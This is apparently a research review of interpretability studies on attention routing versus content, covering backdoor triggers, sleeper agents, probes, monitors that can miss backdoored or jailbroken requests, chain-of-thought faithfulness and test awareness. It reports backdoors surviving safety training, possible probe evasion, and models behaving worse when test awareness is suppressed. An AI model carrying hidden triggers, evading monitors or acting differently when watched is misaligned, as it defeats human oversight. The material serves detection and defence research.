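Heads can also work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small share of heads in reasoning models made contributions strongly associated with not refusing. The evidence supports a role for attention in refusal, but the size of that role and the number of heads involved vary between models.

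### How a trigger changes behavior

Backdoors offer a cleaner test because researchers can choose the trigger and know when it is present. A backdoored model has to recognise the trigger, carry that information forward, and change its output.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced these steps in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during training. When an English text ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase, which is nine tokens long, the model continues in French.

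| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the trigger | Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the nine tokens at the last position | No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten account for 20% to 25% |
| Carry it forward | The signal stays at the last position through the middle layers | Replacing the vector there, at any layer tested, removes nearly all of the effect |
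| Change the output | The MLP in the last layer raises the scores of French words | This MLP accounts for about 62% of the effect |

As a control, Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens. The model then preferred French on 12% of prompts instead of 98%, and no head in the early layers had a noticeable effect. Rearranging the three whole words usually made little difference, but reversing their order lowered the success rate from 99% to 70%. The heads may therefore assemble each word first and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order.

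Routing matters most in the first step. The trigger's tokens contain the information from the start, but it affects the output only after attention heads move it to the last position. By the last few layers, disrupting the other eight trigger positions has almost no effect, because the last position already contains the needed information.

The backdoor also reuses attention heads that have other functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten heads most involved in responding to a trigger with the ten most involved in continuing ordinary French or German text. Fake Latin phrases of the same length served as a control. In Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two groups shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. Removing these heads could therefore damage the model's normal use of language.

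### Triggers in other models

The Gaperon trigger comes at the end of the text, so its information has only a short distance to travel. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) examines "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors, in which the trigger comes before the user's prompt. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors of this kind can survive standard safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the prompt's tokens hardly attend to them. The pattern was strongest in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to give the same reply to every prompt. It was weaker when the model had to write insecure code, which still requires the prompt.

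The model may use the trigger even if average attention to it is low. The averages cover all heads in eight middle layers, so a few heads could carry the trigger's information to the reply without raising the average much. The averages also leave out the other layers.

The researchers at Microsoft used this attention pattern, together with changes in the model's output, in a scanner that works without knowing the trigger in advance. The scanner searches text the model memorised during training for phrases that produce these signs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because the scanner combines several signals, these results don't show how much the attention pattern contributed.

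*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested routing more directly by making single heads in Qwen2.5-7B attend equally to every position. Such a head can still pass on information but can no longer select which positions it comes from. In the layers most important to the backdoor, this lowered the trigger's success rate by 38% to 60%. Some of the drop could come from irrelevant words the head now attends to, but the result suggests that the backdoor depends on selective attention.

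These effects are much larger than those of single heads in Gaperon. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because their backdoors and measurements differ. Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, also found a small group of influential heads in models with backdoors added by fine-tuning. Removing about 3% of the heads cut the trigger's success rate by more than 90%. They then built a vector from the outputs of these heads and used it to change one internal vector in the model. This could suppress the hidden behavior almost completely on inputs with the trigger, or produce it on nearly all clean inputs, so the model does not need to find the trigger once the right internal state is present.

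### Reading the triggered state

Simple classifiers can often detect such a state. In 2024, Anthropic trained linear probes on sleeper agents using generic pairs of examples, such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked if it is doing something dangerous. The training used no information about the trigger or the hidden behavior, yet the probes predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that a different model, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, might not show the same signs.

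Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French text from English. In many of the middle and late layers, the probes labelled the triggered text as English, even though the trigger's signal was present and the model was about to write French. The signal seems to occupy different directions from ordinary French, but the French direction was itself poorly defined in these layers.

A different choice of features can detect it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the same family of models and compared inputs containing the trigger with translation requests and ordinary text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered inputs a feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream reached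 a perfect score of 1.

However, a feature could detect the trigger without controlling the behavior. Activating a feature from the attention or MLP output almost never made the model switch to French. Activating one from the residual stream did so on 89% of inputs without the trigger, and removing a selected group of residual-stream features lowered the rate of French on triggered inputs from 82% to 3%. This is probably because earlier heads had already gathered the trigger's information. It was in the residual stream by layer 15, and removing what one later attention layer added left most of it in place.

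The routing and content explanations are therefore compatible. Early heads determine whether the trigger's information reaches the position that controls the output, and features at that position indicate that it has arrived. Patching the early heads makes the backdoor appear to depend on routing, while patching the residual stream a few layers later makes it appear to depend on content. The same reasoning applies to refusal, although researchers have not traced every step as closely.

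### What a monitor that reads only features can miss

A monitor can catch a harmful request even when the model fails to refuse it. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found that harmfulness features in the middle layers stay substantially active after an attack succeeds. A monitor that reads only refusal features would barely distinguish such a request from a harmless one, since the model refuses neither. Also reading the harmfulness features at the request would show that the model represents the request as harmful but isn't refusing it. Frank notes that Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness representation as a safeguard in this way.

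This may not work against a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, when the trigger was present, models represented harmful requests much like harmless ones. A harmfulness monitor could therefore miss those harmful requests. A probe for the triggered state might still detect them, but only if it reads a suitable feature at a position that information about the trigger has reached. In Gaperon, a probe at the last position would find little sign of the trigger before layer 3.

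A monitor that raises no alarm also doesn't show that a model has no backdoor. Without the trigger, the model never enters the triggered state, so there is nothing for the monitor to detect. The tendency to respond to the trigger exists only in the weights, including the query and key weights that would gather information about the trigger. Antoun and colleagues studied a related problem by training SAEs on text that never contained the trigger. The SAEs still learned features that could switch the model's language, but researchers needed examples with the trigger to work out how it led to the switch.

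After a monitor correctly raises an alarm, someone still has to find the cause. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger from a known hidden behavior, where the trigger was a general condition such as the year being 2028. Their methods, one of which used SAE features, succeeded on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. If an investigator has an input that set off the alarm, tracing which positions the relevant heads attended to could narrow the search to a few words. A QK attribution could then suggest why the heads attended to those words, and so which other inputs might have the same effect.

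## Do models' uses of documents and of their own reasoning depend on routing?

Language models often have to find one item in a long text, such as a fact in a document or an earlier step in their own reasoning. This always requires some routing, but a model's answer can change either because attention heads attend to a different place or because the information in the same place is different.

### Answering from a document

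Researchers often test models by hiding a short fact, the "needle", in a long, unrelated text and then asking about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to look for retrieval heads, which copy information from the text into the answer. They scored each head by the share of the needle's tokens that it seemed to copy. A token counted as copied if the head's largest attention weight was on it when the model wrote the same token. Across four model families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

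When Wu and colleagues disabled the top 50 or so retrieval heads, every model's score on the test fell below 50%, while disabling random heads did much less damage. In one example, the needle was a sentence stating that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, but a model without its retrieval heads suggested going to the beach.

This result alone doesn't establish that the model failed to find the needle, because disabling the heads also stopped them from writing anything. The attention patterns provide some evidence of this failure. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as many heads do when nothing matches.

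*HeadMem* (2026) suggests how these heads find relevant text. Disabling 16 heads lowered a Llama model's score from 82.5 to 54.4 on texts of about 32,000 tokens. The heads search for words from the question, much as induction heads search for an earlier copy of the current token. They miss evidence that shares no tokens with the question.

A document can also contradict what the model learned in training, for example by saying that Paris is in England. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow or ignore such a document as instructed. They found a single direction in the residual stream at the last token that represents this choice. When they removed the instruction and set the value along this direction by hand, the model answered correctly in both modes for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had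 the instruction.

This is evidence for content, since the experiment changed one value at one position. But later layers still had to fetch "England" or "France", and the direction may work by changing their queries.

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that process images and text a document with a false claim about a named thing, such as a building. When they stopped the name's tokens from attending to the document, the models shifted strongly towards the answer from memory. Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers also held the MLP outputs at the name to their values from a run with normal attention. Attention to the document therefore seems to work largely by stopping the MLPs from adding the remembered fact.

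When the models were given a picture instead of the name, blocking attention had little effect, and most of them relied on memory more often. Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country for a building 83% of the time when given a picture and 2% of the time when given the name. Paraselli and colleagues think models take longer to identify the building from a picture, so the document's influence comes too late to stop the MLPs.

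It is also hard to identify which heads determine whether a model relies on a document or on its memory. Earlier researchers sorted heads into "context heads" and "memory heads". In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that two of the four most influential context heads in Gemma-2b had the opposite effect when a coherent paragraph, rather than a single sentence, supported the false claim.

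There is good evidence that models depend on routing to find a passage. Whether they then rely on the passage depends on both routing and content, because early attention changes the MLPs' outputs and a later internal state determines the answer.

### Keeping track of who believes what

To answer questions about a story, a model has to bind each character to the right things, such as a drink. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced it through Llama-3-70B. A simplified version of one of their stories is "Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The model finds the answer as follows:

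1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" contain markers for "second character" and "second object".
2. By layers 33 to 38, heads have copied these markers to "coffee", which also has its own marker for "second drink". The copied markers serve as an address.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so heads copy the same two markers to the last token. There they serve as a pointer.
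4. A later head uses the pointer in its query and the address in its key. The two match, so the head attends to "coffee". It brings back the marker "second drink", but not the word itself.
5. In layers 52 to 56, "second drink" serves as a new pointer. Another head uses it to attend to "coffee" again, and this time copies the word.

Prakash and colleagues use the term "lookback" for each match between a pointer and an address. Unlike an induction head, a lookback relies on the model copying one piece of information to two positions, so that it can attend from the later position to the earlier one.

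To test the last step, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They then copied the vector at the last token from the second story into the first:

| Layers where they copied the vector | Model's answer | What the vector must have contained |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | "beer" | A pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | "tea" | The word itself |

The model answers "beer", which is wrong for both stories, because the pointer from the second story selects the first drink, and that drink is beer in the original story.

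If the story says that one character can see the other, the model uses another lookback to update what the first character knows. In layers 24 to 31, patching only the sentence about who can see whom or only the question and answer tokens had no effect. Patching both together did, as expected if the pointer and address have to match. An experimenter who patched only one of them would wrongly conclude that the information was missing from these layers.

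These experiments replaced whole vectors, but Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, changed only attention patterns. Their prompts put a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, swapped the contents, and asked what was in Box R. The researchers replaced the patterns of one group of heads in Gemma-2-9B with those from a prompt that listed the boxes in the other order. The score for "rabbit", the object the new patterns pointed to, rose by 6.79. As a control, they used patterns from a prompt with different objects but the boxes in the same order. The score for that prompt's answer rose by only 0.26, so the patterns affected where the heads read from but did not carry the object's identity.

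Of the behaviors discussed here, binding comes closest to depending entirely on routing, but the markers that direct each lookback are content that an earlier head had to deliver.

Longer lists need more than order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They found three ways in which models look up what Ann loves:

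- **Positional:** find the item in the first group.
- **Lexical:** find the item in the group that contains "Ann".
- **Reflexive:** follow a direct pointer to the word "ale".

In the middle of a list, the positional mechanism alone accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A formula that used position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely.

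The reflexive pointer is easy to confuse with the answer itself. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the last token's vector from a prompt whose answer was "cod" and patched it into a prompt that never mentioned cod. When they did this at one layer, the model did not answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they did it one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because by then the vector contained the word.

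A model can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave 15 models a sequence of letters and asked whether each letter matched the one a fixed number of places earlier. When the models missed a match, the most important heads had attended to the wrong place only 7% to 16% of the time. Sharpening the attention of three of these heads raised a measure of sensitivity (0 at chance) by about 0.05, while partly removing the identity of the other letters from the residual stream raised it by 0.60.

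Gong concludes that the other letters interfere with the decision after attention has found the right one. This explanation fits the missed matches well. But when a model made a false match with a neighboring letter, its heads had usually attended to that neighbor. Removing a letter's identity also changes the key at its position, so some of the improvement could come from better routing.

*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process audio. Restoring an internal representation in a deep layer corrected most memory failures, while changing attention in the last layer did not help. The second test does not rule out attention errors in earlier layers.

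### Using a written chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to check how the model reached its answer, but this works only if the model uses what it writes.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that matter most in 20 solutions to mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They identified "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. In most of those sentences, the model made a plan, expressed doubt or checked its work. Sentences that carried out calculations received little of this attention.

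Disabling receiver heads hurt the model more than disabling other heads from the same layers, but only when the researchers disabled a great many:

| Heads disabled (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 256 heads is well within the margin of error. Removing over a quarter of a model's heads is also a drastic change, so the result is weak evidence that receiver heads have a special role.

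Bogdan and colleagues chose a sentence in a model's reasoning, blocked all later tokens from attending to it in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first proposed 20, wrote that it would check, and got 19 by another method. It then wrote that the two answers conflicted and explained that leading zeros do not count. Blocking attention to the sentence about checking had an unusually large effect on predictions for the sentence that noted the conflict and for the much later explanation.

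For comparison, the researchers also removed sentences and let the model continue from that point 100 times. If a sentence matters, removing it should change what the model writes next. The two measures agreed only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

A chain of thought is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Blocking can provide evidence about part of this. If blocking a step changes the answer, the model was probably using information from those positions, so the step was not mere decoration. (Some of the change may come from the disturbance, since models never encounter blocked sentences in training.)

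But the information may differ from the sentence's meaning. Suppose the prompt hints that the answer is 19, and the model writes a derivation to justify it. The vectors at the derivation may already contain the hinted answer, so blocking attention to the derivation could change the final answer whether or not the model relied on what it wrote. Editing the words is a better test of whether the model uses their meaning. If changing a 19 in the derivation to 18 changes the answer accordingly, the model used the written number.

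A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. Blocking a sentence leaves the rest of the text in place, and a later sentence may repeat the blocked sentence's result. The model may still have needed the blocked sentence to write the later one. Blocking a written sentence also can't reveal a reason that the model left out. To find out whether a hint mattered, the experimenter has to block or remove the hint itself.

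There is stronger evidence that models need attention to retrieve information from the prompt while they reason. Wu and colleagues found that disabling retrieval heads hurt performance when a model wrote out its reasoning, but hardly affected answers it gave directly. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count items in a long text by listing them first. In two models, disabling selected retrieval heads raised the rate of failure to produce the next item by 60 and 80 percentage points, while disabling random heads raised it by 10 and 6.7 points.

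That study also moved each model's internal record of its progress from a later point in the list to an earlier one. One model then skipped to the item after the later point in 24 of 30 trials, and the other did so in 21 of 30. So the content at the current position determines where the heads attend next.

Written reasoning therefore depends on routing, at least for gathering information from the prompt. It is less certain whether the model uses its stated reasons. Neither removing receiver heads nor blocking attention separates where heads attend from what they read there, and researchers do not seem to have run a pattern-versus-value test on ordinary chains of thought.

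### Recognising words the model did not choose

Prefilling means writing the beginning of a model's reply and having the model continue from there. Some safety tests and jailbreaks use it. In 2025 experiments described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey prefilled an unrelated word and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model tended to call the word an accident. When Lindsey added a representation of the word to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word.

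This suggests that the model compares the word with what it had been about to write. Lindsey proposed that attention heads might make the comparison, much as concordance heads check whether a banana is yellow. If so, the comparison would be the match between a query and a key, so the behavior would depend on routing.

A later study gives evidence for the comparison, but not yet for the role of particular heads. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended requests such as "Think of a food". The model has usually settled on a topic before the first word of its reply. The researchers prefilled the reply with a different topic, such as haggis, and asked the model to judge whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They then replaced the stored keys and values at the user's words with those from a request to describe haggis.

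With this change, the model no longer detected the prefill. In five subject areas, the probability it gave to "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse change made the model label answers it had generated itself as prefilled, in all eight areas tested. Both changes worked even when the researchers made them after the model had finished its answer, so the model must make the comparison just before it reports on the prefill.

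G. and Lindsey tested a simpler explanation, that the model notices that the prefilled words are surprising. They found directions that represent surprise. The part of the change along these directions did not affect the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect.

The experiment replaced keys and values together, so it can't distinguish between two possible mechanisms. In one, the keys contain the intended topic, and heads attend differently when the reply doesn't match it. In the other, heads attend to the user's words whether or not the reply matches, and later layers compare the reply with the intended topic, which the heads copy from the values. Replacing the keys alone and then the values alone would help decide between them. Until someone does this, routing is a plausible but unestablished explanation for how models recognise a prefill.

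Other forms of self-report may work differently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how models detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations. It traced detection to features that suppress later features responsible for answering "No". This explanation is about which features are active rather than where heads attend.

### Behaviors that seem to depend on content

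For some behaviors, the evidence points mainly to what the model represents. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers at OpenAI then used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature that was more active after such training. Amplifying it made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it made a fine-tuned model behave better.

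Turner and colleagues (2025) produced a similar shift in Qwen2.5-14B by training a very simple change to one MLP matrix. They altered no query or key weights, so the shift must have begun with content, although the new persona could still change where later heads attend. The harmful answers also appear on prompts that have little in common, so attention to particular words is unlikely to explain them.

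Awareness of being tested is a less clear case. When Anthropic suppressed representations related to this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which shows that the awareness affects behavior. But a model can suspect a test only after gathering clues from the prompt, such as an implausible company name, and the experiment doesn't show how those clues lead to suspicion.

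Nobody appears to have tested attention patterns and values separately for either persona shifts or test awareness. Researchers could do this for test awareness by comparing two versions of a scenario that differ only in one suspicious detail. If the patterns made the difference, developers could use the features that drew attention to the detail to work out how to make the test more realistic.
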